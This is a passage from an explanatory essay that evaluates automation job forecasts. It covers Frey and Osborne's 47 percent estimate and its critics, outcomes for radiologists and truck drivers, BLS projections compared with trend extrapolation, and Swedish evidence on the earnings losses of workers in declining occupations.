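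Frey and Osborne built on economists' work on offshoring. Blinder had scored occupations using his own judgement, which made his scores hard to reproduce. Others had calculated scores mechanically from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had ranked lawyers and judges among the easiest workers to replace from abroad. Frey and Osborne tried to combine the two approaches by judging a few occupations themselves and using a statistical model to rate the rest.

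### From 70 occupations to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne reached their figure in five steps:

1. They chose 70 occupations about which they felt confident. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read each one's tasks in O*NET and asked whether the best computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of them, given enough data. Occupations got a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. Accountants, cashiers, taxi drivers and dishwashers got a 1. Physicians, clergy, plumbers and waiters got a 0.
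2. They picked nine characteristics from O*NET that they expected to hold machines back. Three describe work with the hands (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces), two describe creativity (originality and fine arts), and four describe dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
3. They fitted a model that learned from the 70 occupations which combinations of the nine characteristics went with a 1. The model gives an occupation a score, f, and converts it into a probability, P = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶠ). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 0.85 gives 0.7.
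4. They used the model to rate all 702 occupations for which they had data, which covered about 138 million jobs in 2010.
5. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was 0.7 or more, and added up the jobs. The total was 47 percent of employment, or about 65 million jobs.

The study estimated a 0.79 probability that heavy truck driving belongs with the occupations a machine could do completely. That figure is not the share of a driver's tasks that machines could do, or the share of drivers who would lose their jobs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that the study implied a fall from a million American grounds workers to 50,000, which treats a probability of 95 percent as a loss of 95 percent of the jobs. His better objection was that no robots were doing that work, and nobody had shown a realistic demonstration of one.

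Frey and Osborne tested the model by fitting it to half of the 70 occupations and using it to predict the labels of the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the model ranked the first higher about 89 percent of the time. But the labels came from the Oxford workshop, so the test shows only that they followed a consistent pattern. The model would have done just as well if the workshop had been consistently wrong about what machines could do.

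### The effect of the cut-off

The 0.7 threshold for high risk is arbitrary, and the headline figure of 47 percent depends heavily on it. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) recalculated the share of American jobs at high risk with other thresholds. Their figure at 0.7 is slightly higher than 47 percent because they left out self-employed people.

| Lowest probability counted as high risk | Share of jobs at high risk (percent) |
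|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2 |
| 0.70 | 48.2 |
| 0.90 | 31.2 |
| 0.95 | 16.7 |

They also fitted two simpler models to the same 70 labels. At the strictest threshold, these gave about 30 and 47 percent, compared with 17 percent for Frey and Osborne's model.

Some large occupations were close to the high-risk threshold. Frey and Osborne had labelled delivery drivers as automatable and maids as not automatable, but the model gave both a probability of 0.69, so neither counted towards the 47 percent. They regarded such disagreements as a strength, because the model could correct their labelling mistakes.

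Coelli and Borland thought the labels were the weakest part of the method. The workshop labelled accountants as automatable, although their O*NET task list includes interviewing workers, advising management and designing the accounting systems that a machine would run. The workshop also assumed that enough data would be available. Collecting information is an important part of twelve of the thirteen professional and technical occupations it labelled as automatable, so this assumption left out some of the work a machine would have to do.

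The ratings also contradict Frey and Osborne's theory about manual work. They expected jobs that need manual dexterity to be hard to automate, yet the occupations they rated high-risk average 36 on their dexterity scale, compared with 22 for the low-risk ones.

### Why another team got 9 percent

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6 percent in South Korea to 12 percent in Austria. The three economists used a survey of individual workers' tasks to estimate the risk for each worker rather than each occupation, because people with the same job title often do different things. One bookkeeper may spend all day entering figures while another spends half of it talking to clients. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage,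 2017), they calculated that allowing for these differences cut the American figure from 38 to 9 percent.

The explanation is sensible, but it may not account for most of the fall. Coelli and Borland argue that the fall comes mainly from the survey's coarse categories, which sort all workers into only 39 occupational groups. Suppose two occupations of equal size have ratings of 0.95 and 0.25. Rated separately, half of their workers are above the 0.7 line for high risk. If a survey puts the occupations in one group, all the workers get the average rating of 0.6, and the share at high risk drops to zero even though no task has become harder to automate.

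Frey and Osborne gave a different reply ten years after their original study. They argued that machines seldom take over a job by copying each of its tasks. Electric streetlights put lamplighters out of work, though no robot could carry ladders and climb lampposts. Anyone who had counted how many of a lamplighter's tasks a machine could do would have called the job safe. This is a weakness in both the 9 percent and the 47 percent figures, since the workshop also began from a list of tasks, although it tried to allow for simplifying them.

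### Was it a forecast?

Frey and Osborne's main defence is that they rated the technical potential for automation and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They pointed out that employers may prefer cheap workers to expensive machines, that regulators and the public may resist, and that machines taking over some tasks may free people to do others. On that reading, job counts from 2018 or 2026 cannot refute the 47 percent estimate.

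The defence is only partly convincing because *The Future of Employment* also contains predictions. Frey and Osborne wrote that high-probability occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. They predicted that a first wave of automation would probably replace most transport and logistics workers, most office support workers and many production workers. Automation would then slow down until engineers solved the harder problems. They also expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers, which would have ended the long decline of middle-wage jobs relative to better- and worse-paid ones.

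These forecasts cover which occupations automation will affect and in what order, but not when. There is little evidence for the predicted pause between waves. Frey and Osborne inferred it from the small number of occupations with middling probabilities of automation, but Coelli and Borland point out that a model of this kind pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1 when about half of the occupations it is trained on are labelled automatable.

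### American jobs from 2013 to 2018

To test the ratings fairly, Coelli and Borland asked whether occupations with higher ratings had grown more slowly, rather than whether half of all jobs had disappeared. They used government employment counts for 701 of the 702 occupations and gave larger occupations more weight.

Occupations rated at higher risk grew more slowly. An occupation with a rating of 0 typically grew by 13 percent over the five years, and one with a rating of 1 by about 6 percent. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.006), but the ratings explained little of the variation between occupations (R² = 0.024). When Coelli and Borland compared occupations above and below 0.7, the high-risk group grew by 7.4 percent and the rest by 10.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

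They then compared the ratings with the older theory of routine work, which sorts jobs into four groups by whether they are mental or manual and routine or non-routine. These groups alone gave an R² of 0.082, and adding Frey and Osborne's ratings raised it only to 0.084. With the groups included, the estimated effect of the ratings shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.345). A more detailed index of routine work gave a similar result.

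Office and sales jobs, which Coelli and Borland classed as routine and mental, grew by only about 1 percent, compared with 11 or 12 percent in each of the other three groups. The Oxford ratings had put 81 percent of these workers at high risk, so Frey and Osborne were right about them, but a forecaster using only the theory of routine work would have made the same prediction.

The ratings did badly where they departed from that theory. They rated almost half of workers in non-routine manual jobs as at high risk, many of them in low-paid services, but employment in that group grew as fast as in professional and managerial work. Personal care aides, who help old or disabled people at home, were rated 0.74, but their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million in 2013 to more than 2 million in 2018. Home health aides, who do much of the same work, were rated 0.39. The two occupations, which American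 statisticians now usually report together, had about 4.3 million jobs in 2024.

Frey and Osborne's theory about manual work did somewhat better than their ratings. Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing the least manual skill grew about 6 percentage points less than those in the middle, though those needing the most grew no faster than the middle group.

Five years is a short time over which to judge a claim about "a decade or two". The test is also demanding, because it gives forecasters no credit for being right about clerks for the same reason as everyone else. That is the correct standard for deciding whether new ratings add information, but someone who used them in 2013 to avoid filing jobs would still have received good advice.

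### Europe and the OECD countries from 2012 to 2019

The OECD's own ratings put 14 percent of jobs in its member countries at high risk. A later OECD summary gives 10 percent for the United States. The economists Georgieff and Milanez compared these ratings with employment in 38 broad occupations in 21 countries, most of them European, and the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises their results.

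Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half. The OECD concluded that its ratings had been good predictors. The few occupations that shrank included printing and handicraft workers, metal and machinery workers, skilled farmers and sales workers. The largest fall was 13.5 percent, among a miscellaneous group of clerks.

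Some occupations clearly went against the predictions. The OECD had ranked food preparation assistants first, with half of their jobs at high risk, but they were the second-fastest-growing occupation. Assemblers had the third-highest risk, and their employment also grew faster than average. Employment of sales workers fell, although they ranked just inside the safer half of occupations.

The 12-percentage-point gap is much larger than the one in the United States, partly because the studies weight occupations differently. Georgieff and Milanez gave every occupation the same weight, so a small one such as computing professionals, which grew 51 percent, raised the safer half's average as much as a very large one with the same growth would have.

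The comparison also did not test the ratings against simpler predictions. The riskier half consists largely of factory, farm, building and clerical jobs, and the safer half includes nearly all managers and professionals. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Ranking occupations by education, or assuming that professional work would keep growing as it had for a century, would have given much of the same result.

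The study also found that employment rates for people with little education did not fall relative to those of other groups, mainly because there were fewer such people. Their share of the working-age population dropped by 4 percentage points in seven years, and those who remained became more concentrated in the riskiest occupations. Workers' time with their current employer also fell slightly more in riskier occupations, especially among older workers. Each extra 10 points of risk was associated with a further drop of about a month over the seven years, so any extra disruption for incumbents was small on average.

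Countries with higher average automation risk did not have slower employment growth. The ratings were somewhat useful for comparing occupations within a country, but not for predicting which countries would lose jobs.

### The occupations that everyone cited

Writers on automation usually argued from examples such as truck drivers, cashiers and paralegals. In a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics article, agency economist Michael Handel collected 27 of these occupations from four widely cited works and looked up what had happened to them.

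Employment in the 27 high-risk occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 percent growth across all jobs. Handel identified ten occupations threatened mainly by newer robots and AI, and these grew by 13.9 percent. Older computer technology, such as websites and office software, had already affected the other seventeen, which grew by only 2.7 percent. As with the telephone dial, the older technology was still affecting jobs decades after the warnings about it, when people were already worrying about a newer one.

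The table shows some of the 27, with the growth the agency had projected for each and the rating Frey and Osborne later gave it.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's rating | Projected growth, 2008–18 (percent) | Actual growth, 2008–18 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | −11 | −51 |
| Labourers and freight movers | 0.85 | −1 | 28 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 13 | 9 |
| Janitors | 0.66 | 4 | 1 |
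| Reservation and ticket agents | 0.61 | 8 | −21 |
| Financial advisers | 0.58 | 30 | 30 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 18 | 32 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | −3 | −41 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 22 | 49 |
| News analysts and reporters | 0.11 (reporters) | −6 | −28 |

The period begins five years before Frey and Osborne published, so this is only a rough check on their ratings. They were right about telemarketers, though Handel attributes most of the fall in telemarketing jobs to caller ID and do-not-call registries. They gave low or middling ratings to programmers and reporters, whose occupations were among those that shrank the most. Blinder had put programmers at the top of his offshoring list, and the agency's researchers blame offshoring for most of their decline. Reporters lost work because the internet took their employers' readers and advertising, which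 no one could have predicted from a list of a reporter's tasks.

The agency's own projections were close for the 27 occupations combined, at 7.8 percent, but often far off for individual occupations. Handel had a professional interest in the comparison, since it tests the agency's projections against its critics' claims, but the figures are public and the table includes the large misses.

Some of the cited examples were doubtful from the start. One writer claimed that tax software had put hundreds of thousands of tax preparers' jobs at risk, but the occupation had never employed 100,000 people. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers fell by 0.3 percent between 2008 and 2018. In 2012 a start-up demonstrated a machine that could make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers then suggested that fast-food employment could fall by a quarter to a half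 by about 2030. Employment of fast-food and counter workers grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018.

### Radiologists

In a 2025 interview with Investment Reports, Carl Benedikt Frey recalled that machine learning had opened areas such as diagnostics and driving to automation. Radiologists and truck drivers became the standard examples.

In 2013, Frey and Osborne labelled physicians and surgeons, a group that includes radiologists, as not automatable. Three years later Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five or ten years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, an article in a leading radiology publication also warned that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

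The American Medical Association counted 36,493 radiologists treating patients in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. Their share of all physicians fell from 4.55 percent in 2010 to 4.26 percent in 2019, but the decline began well before the software was good enough to cause it. Payment rules for scans, the age of the population and the number of radiologists who retire also affect the figure.

Hinton's ten years end in 2026. By 2025, American hospitals were short of radiologists, and radiology training programmes offered a record number of places, about 1,200. Hinton conceded that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Machines did learn to read many scans as well as specialists, so his claim about the task held up much better than his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists.

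### Truck drivers

Trucking is a better test of Frey and Osborne's predictions because they rated it at high risk and expected most transport workers to be in the first wave of automation. The United States had 1.8 million heavy truck drivers in 2008 and 1.96 million in 2018. In its 2019–29 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 2.06 million in 2029, but there were already about 2.2 million by 2024.

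Part of the error came from counting workers by job title. Handel notes that some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks counted three million drivers, including people who make deliveries or sell goods from their vans. Heavy-truck drivers made up 1.7 million of these, and even that group includes people who drive cement mixers around building sites. The self-driving trucks that companies were developing were best suited to long motorway journeys.

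The forecast may still come true for some drivers. In 2025 the company Aurora began commercial deliveries in Texas without a human at the wheel, although it soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. If driverless trucks spread quickly from now on, Frey and Osborne will have been right that truck driving would be automated but wrong about how early it would happen compared with other occupations. People who ignored the forecast in 2013 and became truck drivers have had more than a decade of work.

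### Frey and Osborne look again

Frey and Osborne (2023) returned to their ratings in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* after ChatGPT appeared. They described the 47 percent as the share of jobs "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics, a milder term than "at risk". They asked whether they had underestimated how much machines would soon be able to do, but did not compare their ratings with what had happened to employment.

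Frey and Osborne later revised some of their 2013 predictions. They had regarded creative work and dealing with people as safe from automation, and had rated journalists, scientists and software engineers as low risk. Ten years later, they thought AI could do much of the work that involves dealing with people remotely, and creative work that mainly recombines existing ideas. They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting others in person, on truly original ideas, or on handling objects in unpredictable places.

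Frey and Osborne reversed their forecast for travel agents. In 2013 they put the job's probability of automation at only 0.099, although travel agents were already one of the best-known examples of workers displaced by the internet. In 2023 they expected travel agents to disappear, along with telemarketers and call-centre operators.

They also changed their view of how workers would be harmed. They expected generative AI to lower established workers' pay rather than cause widespread job losses, because it would help beginners do work that once needed experience. They compared this to Uber, whose drivers could use satellite navigation instead of knowing the streets. Frey and colleagues had found that when Uber entered a city, taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent but the number of jobs did not fall. Counting jobs could not test this forecast, because it was about established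 workers' pay.

Frey and Osborne based their 2023 list of work safe from automation partly on the expectation that larger models would bring little further progress without new breakthroughs. AI has since advanced far beyond the models of 2023, so that list may have become outdated faster than their 2013 one.

### How large the losses were

If the 47 percent is a forecast, it implies very unusual job losses. Handel calculated that an occupation shrinking by a quarter every decade loses 44 percent of its jobs in twenty years. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15 percent of American occupations shrank that fast, and they held only 9 percent of all jobs in 1999.

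Employment fell most in occupations that older technology had already threatened. In those years it fell by 80 percent among word processors and typists and by 90 percent among telephone operators. Together, the occupations that shrank by more than 45 percent lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 percent of the 1999 total. Even including losses to imports and offshoring, that share is less than a tenth of the 47 percent of jobs rated at high risk.

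In the slides *Occupational Projections, Automation, and the Future of Work*, Handel estimates that the share of American jobs in Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations will probably fall by 2 to 4 percentage points between 2010 and 2030. He also found that Bureau of Labor Statistics projections predicted changes in the size of Frey and Osborne's three risk groups over eight years better than their ratings did.

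The twenty-year forecast period ends in 2030 if counted from 2010, or in 2033 if counted from publication. But the United States had about 170 million jobs in 2024, up from about 143 million in 2010, and employment in the high-risk occupations was still growing in 2018. For the most alarming reading of the 47 percent to come true, nearly all the high-risk jobs would have to disappear in the few years that remain.

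The forecast did better at predicting relative growth, since high-risk occupations grew more slowly than others in both the United States and the OECD countries. Most of this success came from office, sales and factory work, where employment had been weak for years. Generative AI has now drawn attention to writers and programmers, who were rated at low or medium risk in 2013.

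## Do forecasts beat simply extending past trends?

Forecasts usually beat extending past trends, but not by much. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has published career outlooks since 1946, and those from the 1940s to the 1990s were only slightly more accurate than assuming that each occupation would keep growing as it had in the previous decade. Frey and Osborne's ratings raise a similar doubt, since they did best on office and factory jobs that were already in decline. Predicting that a shrinking occupation will keep shrinking may help a school leaver choose a career, but it is little evidence that the forecaster understands the technology.

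### How BLS projects an occupation

BLS projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations, and its basic method has changed little since the late 1970s. BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of the agency's methods handbook, describes six steps:

1. Analysts take the Census Bureau's population projection and estimate how many people in each age, sex and ethnic group will be working or looking for work, mostly by extending past trends.
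2. They feed this labour force into a model of the whole economy, which gives total output in the target year on the assumption of full employment.
3. They divide that output among the things that households, firms, governments and foreign customers will buy.
4. They use input-output tables, as Leontief and Duchin did, to work out how much each industry has to produce.
5. They estimate how many workers each industry will need from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that stands for technical change.
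6. They divide each industry's workers among occupations. In 2019, for instance, flight attendants were 25.8 percent of airline staff and ticket agents 13.9 percent. Analysts raise or lower these shares where research points to a change.

An occupation can shrink in these projections even if the way people do the work doesn't change. In Atalay's example, manufacturing and services each employ half of all workers, and half of manufacturing workers have production jobs. Services have no production jobs, so production workers are 25 percent of the workforce. If manufacturing falls to 20 percent of employment, production workers fall to 10 percent, even if every factory keeps the same mix of staff.

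BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* explains that technology can affect the projections in two ways. It can reduce the number of workers an industry needs for a given output (step 5) or change the mix of workers (step 6). Only the change in mix distinguishes between typists and accountants in the same firm, and it depends heavily on analysts' judgement. BLS generally makes such adjustments conservatively, "where there is convincing evidence for a change", according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

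BLS also assumes that technology will advance at its past overall pace, and warns that its methods "are not designed for extremely rapid structural change". It says the assumption has generally held because employers take time to fit a new technology into their business. BLS analysts extend past relationships at nearly every step, so comparing their forecasts with a simple trend mostly tests the judgement they add.

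The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calls its figures projections, meaning what would happen under stated assumptions such as no pandemic and no major new war. Frey and Osborne defended their 47 percent estimate in a similar way. But BLS publishes its projections partly to help people choose careers, and it evaluates their accuracy itself, so it is fair to compare them with what happened.

### How much of the pattern did forecasters explain?

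Atalay compared several forecasts on the same scale, sorting American jobs into 100 groups of related occupations and measuring how each group's share of the workforce changed between 2010 and 2019. BLS's 2010 projections explained 25.6 percent of the variation in growth, compared with 16.3 percent for its 2000–10 projections.

Frey and Osborne's ratings explained 18.5 percent of the variation in growth across groups for 2010–19. Over those nine years, a group rated 1 typically grew about 23 percentage points less than a group rated 0. An average of two offshorability indices, one of them Blinder's, explained 6.5 percent.

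Together, the BLS projections and the Oxford ratings explained 33.9 percent of the variation, 8.3 points more than the projections alone. The ratings therefore contained some information that BLS had missed or used too cautiously. For example, BLS expected financial clerks and sales supervisors to decline at similar rates, but adding the ratings made the outlook noticeably worse for the clerks than for the supervisors. However, Atalay chose the weights after seeing the outcomes, so a forecaster in 2010 could not have used them. Frey and Osborne also published the Oxford ratings in 2013, three years into the nine-year period.

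Atalay did not include a forecast that extends past growth. Frey and Osborne's ratings closely follow how routine an occupation is, and routine jobs had been declining for decades. Some of the 18.5 percent may therefore come from a trend that anyone could have extended.

### Why the same ratings also scored 2.4 percent

Coelli and Borland found that Frey and Osborne's ratings explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth. Coelli and Borland's study differs from Atalay's in its measure of growth, level of detail, period and weighting.

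Coelli and Borland measured growth in the number of jobs, while Atalay measured growth in shares of the workforce. This difference alone doesn't affect R², because converting one measure into the other rescales every occupation's figure in the same way.

The level of detail probably matters most. Coelli and Borland compared 701 separate occupations. Accidents that affect one occupation, such as the do-not-call registries that hurt telemarketers, partly cancel out in a group of several. Atalay notes that every measure predicts less well at a finer level. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be:

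- Suppose the ratings explain 2.4 percent of the variation between single occupations, and the other 97.6 percent is independent chance.
- Suppose also that all seven occupations in a group have the same rating.
- Averaging over the seven divides the chance variation by seven, to 13.9.
- The ratings then explain 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 13.9) = 15 percent.

Real groups are less uniform, so the true effect is smaller, but grouping alone could account for much of the gap.

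A longer period has a similar effect, because steady trends add up over nine years while many temporary fluctuations cancel out. Coelli and Borland had only five years of data. They also gave large occupations more weight, so the Oxford model's ratings looked much less accurate when the number of personal care aides, whom it had rated at high risk, nearly doubled. Atalay appears to have counted every group equally.

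A college deciding how many places to offer on office courses can use the accuracy figure for broad groups of occupations, but someone choosing a single occupation should expect accuracy closer to Coelli and Borland's figure.

### Turning explained variation into odds

Explained variation is hard to use as advice. A more practical number is the chance that an occupation in the worse-rated half will also end up in the slower-growing half. Let r be the correlation between forecast and outcome, ignoring its sign, which is the square root of R². If both follow a bell curve, then

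chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. Write actual growth as

y = rx + √(1 − r²) × z

where x is the forecast and z is everything the forecaster did not foresee, all in standard deviations from the average. On a chart with x and z as its axes, the occupations spread equally in every direction from the centre. Those with poor forecasts fill one half of the chart. Those with slow growth fill another half, turned from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The share of the first half that the second one covers is 1 − arccos(r) ÷ π, which equals the formula above. If r is 0 the two halves overlap by exactly half, and if r is 1 they coincide.

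| Forecast and outcome | R² (percent) | r | Chance of landing in the slower half (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLS and Oxford ratings combined, 2010–19 | 33.9 | 0.58 | 70 |
| BLS projections, 2010–19 | 25.6 | 0.51 | 67 |
| Oxford ratings, 2010–19 | 18.5 | 0.43 | 64 |
| BLS projections, 2000–10 | 16.3 | 0.40 | 63 |
| Offshorability, 2010–19 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 58 |
| Oxford ratings, 701 occupations, 2013–18 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 55 |

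The Oxford ratings put 64 percent of groups in the correct half, or roughly two for every one they put in the wrong half. A coin toss would get 50 percent right. The figures are approximate, particularly for these ratings, which bunch near 0 and 1 instead of following a bell curve.

The agency's own figures for a similar measure are in the same range. BLS reports that it was right 67 percent of the time about which occupational groups would outgrow the economy in 2012–22, and 52 percent of the time for 2008–18, barely better than chance. Two other evaluations of periods that included the 2007–09 recession gave 57 and 58 percent.

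Extreme ratings are more reliable than these averages suggest. If r is 0.43, an occupation rated 1.5 standard deviations worse than average, which puts it among roughly the worst 7 percent, has about a 76 percent chance of being in the slower-growing half. For an occupation rated only a quarter of a standard deviation worse, the chance is 55 percent. An occupation in the slower half may still grow, since most occupations grow in most decades.

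### Eight decades of career advice

The longest test of forecasts against a trend is in the economist Maxim Massenkoff's 2025 working paper, *How predictable is job destruction?* The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produced its first outlook in 1946, and early editions described job prospects mostly in words. Massenkoff used a language model to turn these descriptions into numbers and compared them with later employment.

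The old BLS outlooks often reasoned from particular social changes. According to NPR's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), BLS expected more work for archaeologists because highway builders would dig up artefacts, more for vets because suburban families would keep dogs, and less for barbers because men were growing their hair. Some of its reasoning failed. A 1963 outlook, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?*, expected supersonic airliners to slow the growth in jobs for pilots.

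The BLS outlooks nevertheless distinguished faster-growing occupations from slower-growing ones. According to NPR, the third of occupations with the best outlooks grew by 57 percent over two decades, while the third with the worst outlooks still grew by 12 percent.

Extending the previous decade's growth worked almost as well as the BLS predictions. Massenkoff concluded that the predictions were "not that much better than a naive forecast", in a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, and told NPR that the BLS outlook "wins out a little bit". In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a later paper for the AI company Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) wrote more strongly that the government's forecasts had added little to a straight-line extension of past trends. Past trends work well because occupations usually decline over decades, so most declines are already visible in the previous ten years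 of data.

The language model's training text may include information about which jobs later disappeared, which could make the old outlooks look more accurate than they were. The trend comes from employment counts and would not get the same boost, so correcting for this bias would narrow BLS's small lead or reverse it.

NPR counts a 1940s BLS forecast about telegraph operators as a failure, but it may have been right. BLS wrote that the decline in operators would "probably not be sharp enough to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs". Although the occupation has since disappeared, BLS expected it to shrink and predicted only that layoffs would not be heavy and prolonged. Checking that prediction would require layoff records, because the number of operators doesn't show how many were laid off.

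### Where the trend failed

The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) finds a clearer advantage for BLS. It tested forecasts for 647 occupations in 36 states between 2014 and 2024, comparing BLS's national projections and the states' own projections with a trend forecast that repeated each occupation's growth from 2009 to 2014.

| Forecast | Correlation with actual growth | Average error (percentage points) | Direction right (percent, approximate) |
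|---|---|---|---|
| BLS national | 0.23 | 28.2 | 60 |
| State | 0.27 | 28.5 | 60 |
| Five-year trend | 0.04 | 34.7 | 50 |

By the formula above, the BLS projections put an occupation in the correct half about 57 percent of the time, while the trend forecast did so about 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance. But the trend forecast was the closest on average growth, at 8.7 percent compared with an actual 8.3 percent.

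The test put the trend forecasts at a disadvantage for two reasons. The five years of past growth began during a recession, so they measured recovery as well as long-term change. The 2014 count was also both the end of the trend period and the start of the scored period. If a survey counted too many welders in Idaho in 2014, it would exaggerate their earlier growth and understate their later growth, making the trend look like a worse predictor than it is. Such errors are common in surveys of small occupations in small states. Massenkoff's longer, national comparison is less vulnerable to them, so it better shows whether a well-measured trend can predict as well as BLS.

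None of the three forecasts was accurate. The average error was about 28 points, more than three times the average growth. Employment of heavy truck drivers grew over 15 points more than even the average state projection. Over the same decade, BLS predicted the direction correctly for 86 percent of occupational groups nationally, compared with about 60 percent here. The gap is partly because unexpected changes do not cancel out in a single state's count of a single occupation.

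BLS's evaluations of its own projections also show a small advantage, though only over the weaker benchmark of assuming that each occupation's share of jobs stays the same. For detailed occupations in 2014–24, the gaps between projected and actual shares add up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the benchmark. These totals count each misplaced job twice, once in the occupation with too many jobs and once in the occupation with too few. Halving them shows that 9.8 percent of jobs in the BLS projection would have to move to a different occupation to match reality, compared with about 10.6 percent for the benchmark.

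The difference is about 0.75 percent of jobs, or roughly 1.3 million of the 170 million in 2024. BLS was closer than the benchmark for 475 detailed occupations and further off for 345. Its lead was smaller for 2012–22, with BLS at 17.1 points and the benchmark at 17.8.

Much of BLS's lead over the benchmark in 2014–24 came from two job groups in long decline. For production jobs, BLS's projected share was off by 0.29 points, compared with 0.84 for the benchmark. For office and administrative jobs, it was off by 1.44 points, compared with 2.07. Extending past trends would have predicted at least part of both declines.

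### Too little change

BLS projections have often understated change. Veneri (1997) found the agency's projections for 1995 too conservative. They got the direction right for all nine major groups, but employment was higher than projected in six. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, argues that BLS usually gets the direction right but has understated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For example, it projected 23 percent growth for data scientists, but actual growth was 553 percent. It also expected the long decline in secretaries to level off.

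This looks like plain timidity, but Atalay's results suggest that much of it is justified. In the 2010s, a group that BLS projected to grow 10 points faster than another did on average grow about 11 points faster. For the 2000s the figure was about 9 points. The projections were therefore about the right size on average. Yet actual growth rates varied more than twice as much as the projected ones, which follows from the same regressions:

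spread of actual growth ÷ spread of projected growth = slope ÷ r = 1.079 ÷ 0.506 ≈ 2.1

For the 2000s the ratio is 2.3. Both ratios are close to Heppner's factor, though Heppner may have measured change differently. The extra variation came from surprises, and a forecaster who does not know which occupations will have them should not guess. If BLS had doubled its projected differences between groups to make them look realistic, its average squared error in the 2010s would have been about a quarter larger, and the projections would have lost most of their advantage over predicting the same growth for every group.

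A single projected figure hides the range of possible outcomes. Heppner recommends that BLS publish ranges, which would let readers see that a projected fall of 5 percent is compatible with an actual fall of 30 percent.

Caution does not excuse every forecasting error. Heppner says early signs of demand for data scientists were already visible. BLS also expected retail sales employment to hold steady, but *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) reports that it fell by 25 percent in a decade, probably because online retail improved. Extending a flat trend would also have missed that fall.

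Forecasters can add most at turning points, which a trend forecast cannot predict. The forecasters of the 1980s predicted one when they expected the long rise in clerical work's share of jobs to end. Such cases are rare, so they have little effect on averages over hundreds of occupations. Turning points may be becoming more common, however. Deming and colleagues describe the labour market after the pandemic as changing very rapidly, though they leave open whether that will last. If it does, a trend from the previous decade will be a worse guide than it was in Massenkoff's data.

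### What an unforeseen decline cost workers

Some occupations shrink even though their official outlook did not predict it. Edin and colleagues used BLS's 1986 handbook to identify such cases in their study of Swedish workers. This let them compare people who did similar work and had similar official prospects in the mid-1980s, but whose occupations later diverged in employment. In their example, typists almost vanished while the number of secretaries grew.

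Employment in the declining occupations grew 18 to 33 percent less than in the others. After controlling for what forecasters had expected, workers in the declining occupations lost an average of 2 to 5 percent of their earnings over the 28 years from 1986 to 2013, or roughly 7 to 17 months of average pay. This probably overstates their loss relative to a world without technological change, because the workers they were compared with probably gained from that change.

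The losses were modest mainly because workers changed occupations. For every 10 percent that an occupation's employment fell relative to others, its original workers were about 7 to 10 percent less likely to be in it in 2013, but their total earnings fell by only about 1 percent and their time in work by even less. Edin and colleagues attribute about a third of the lost employment to unemployment and just under a tenth to retraining. Middle-aged workers also retired slightly earlier.

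People who lose their jobs in mass layoffs do worse than workers in slowly declining occupations. Earlier Swedish studies found losses of 4 to 6 percent of annual earnings five to ten years later, and American studies found losses of 7 to 14 percent or more. These figures are not directly comparable with losses over a whole career, but they fit the idea that a slow decline gives people time to leave. Workers in the declining Swedish occupations lost more during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008, when other jobs were harder to find.

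For the worst-paid third of workers in each occupation, the loss of 8 to 11 percent came to between two and three years' pay. A simple economic model predicts the opposite, that the best-paid workers lose most. If typists could become cashiers at no cost, the worst typists would lose little because they would be nearly as well suited to cashier work, while the best would lose most because few of them would be equally good cashiers.

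The Swedish results fit a different version of the model, in which changing occupation is costly, but less so for people who will be good at the new job, perhaps because they find one sooner. If some employers also dismiss people, low earners have to move, while high earners may choose to. In the data, low earners were more likely than middle earners to leave their original occupation, and high earners possibly were too.

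BLS gives one figure per occupation, so even a perfect forecast in 1986 would have been the same for the best-paid typist and the worst-paid one. The people in this study were 25 to 36 when it began, so they had decades to change careers, and the decline they faced lasted about thirty years.

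## Why does what a machine can do not settle who loses work?

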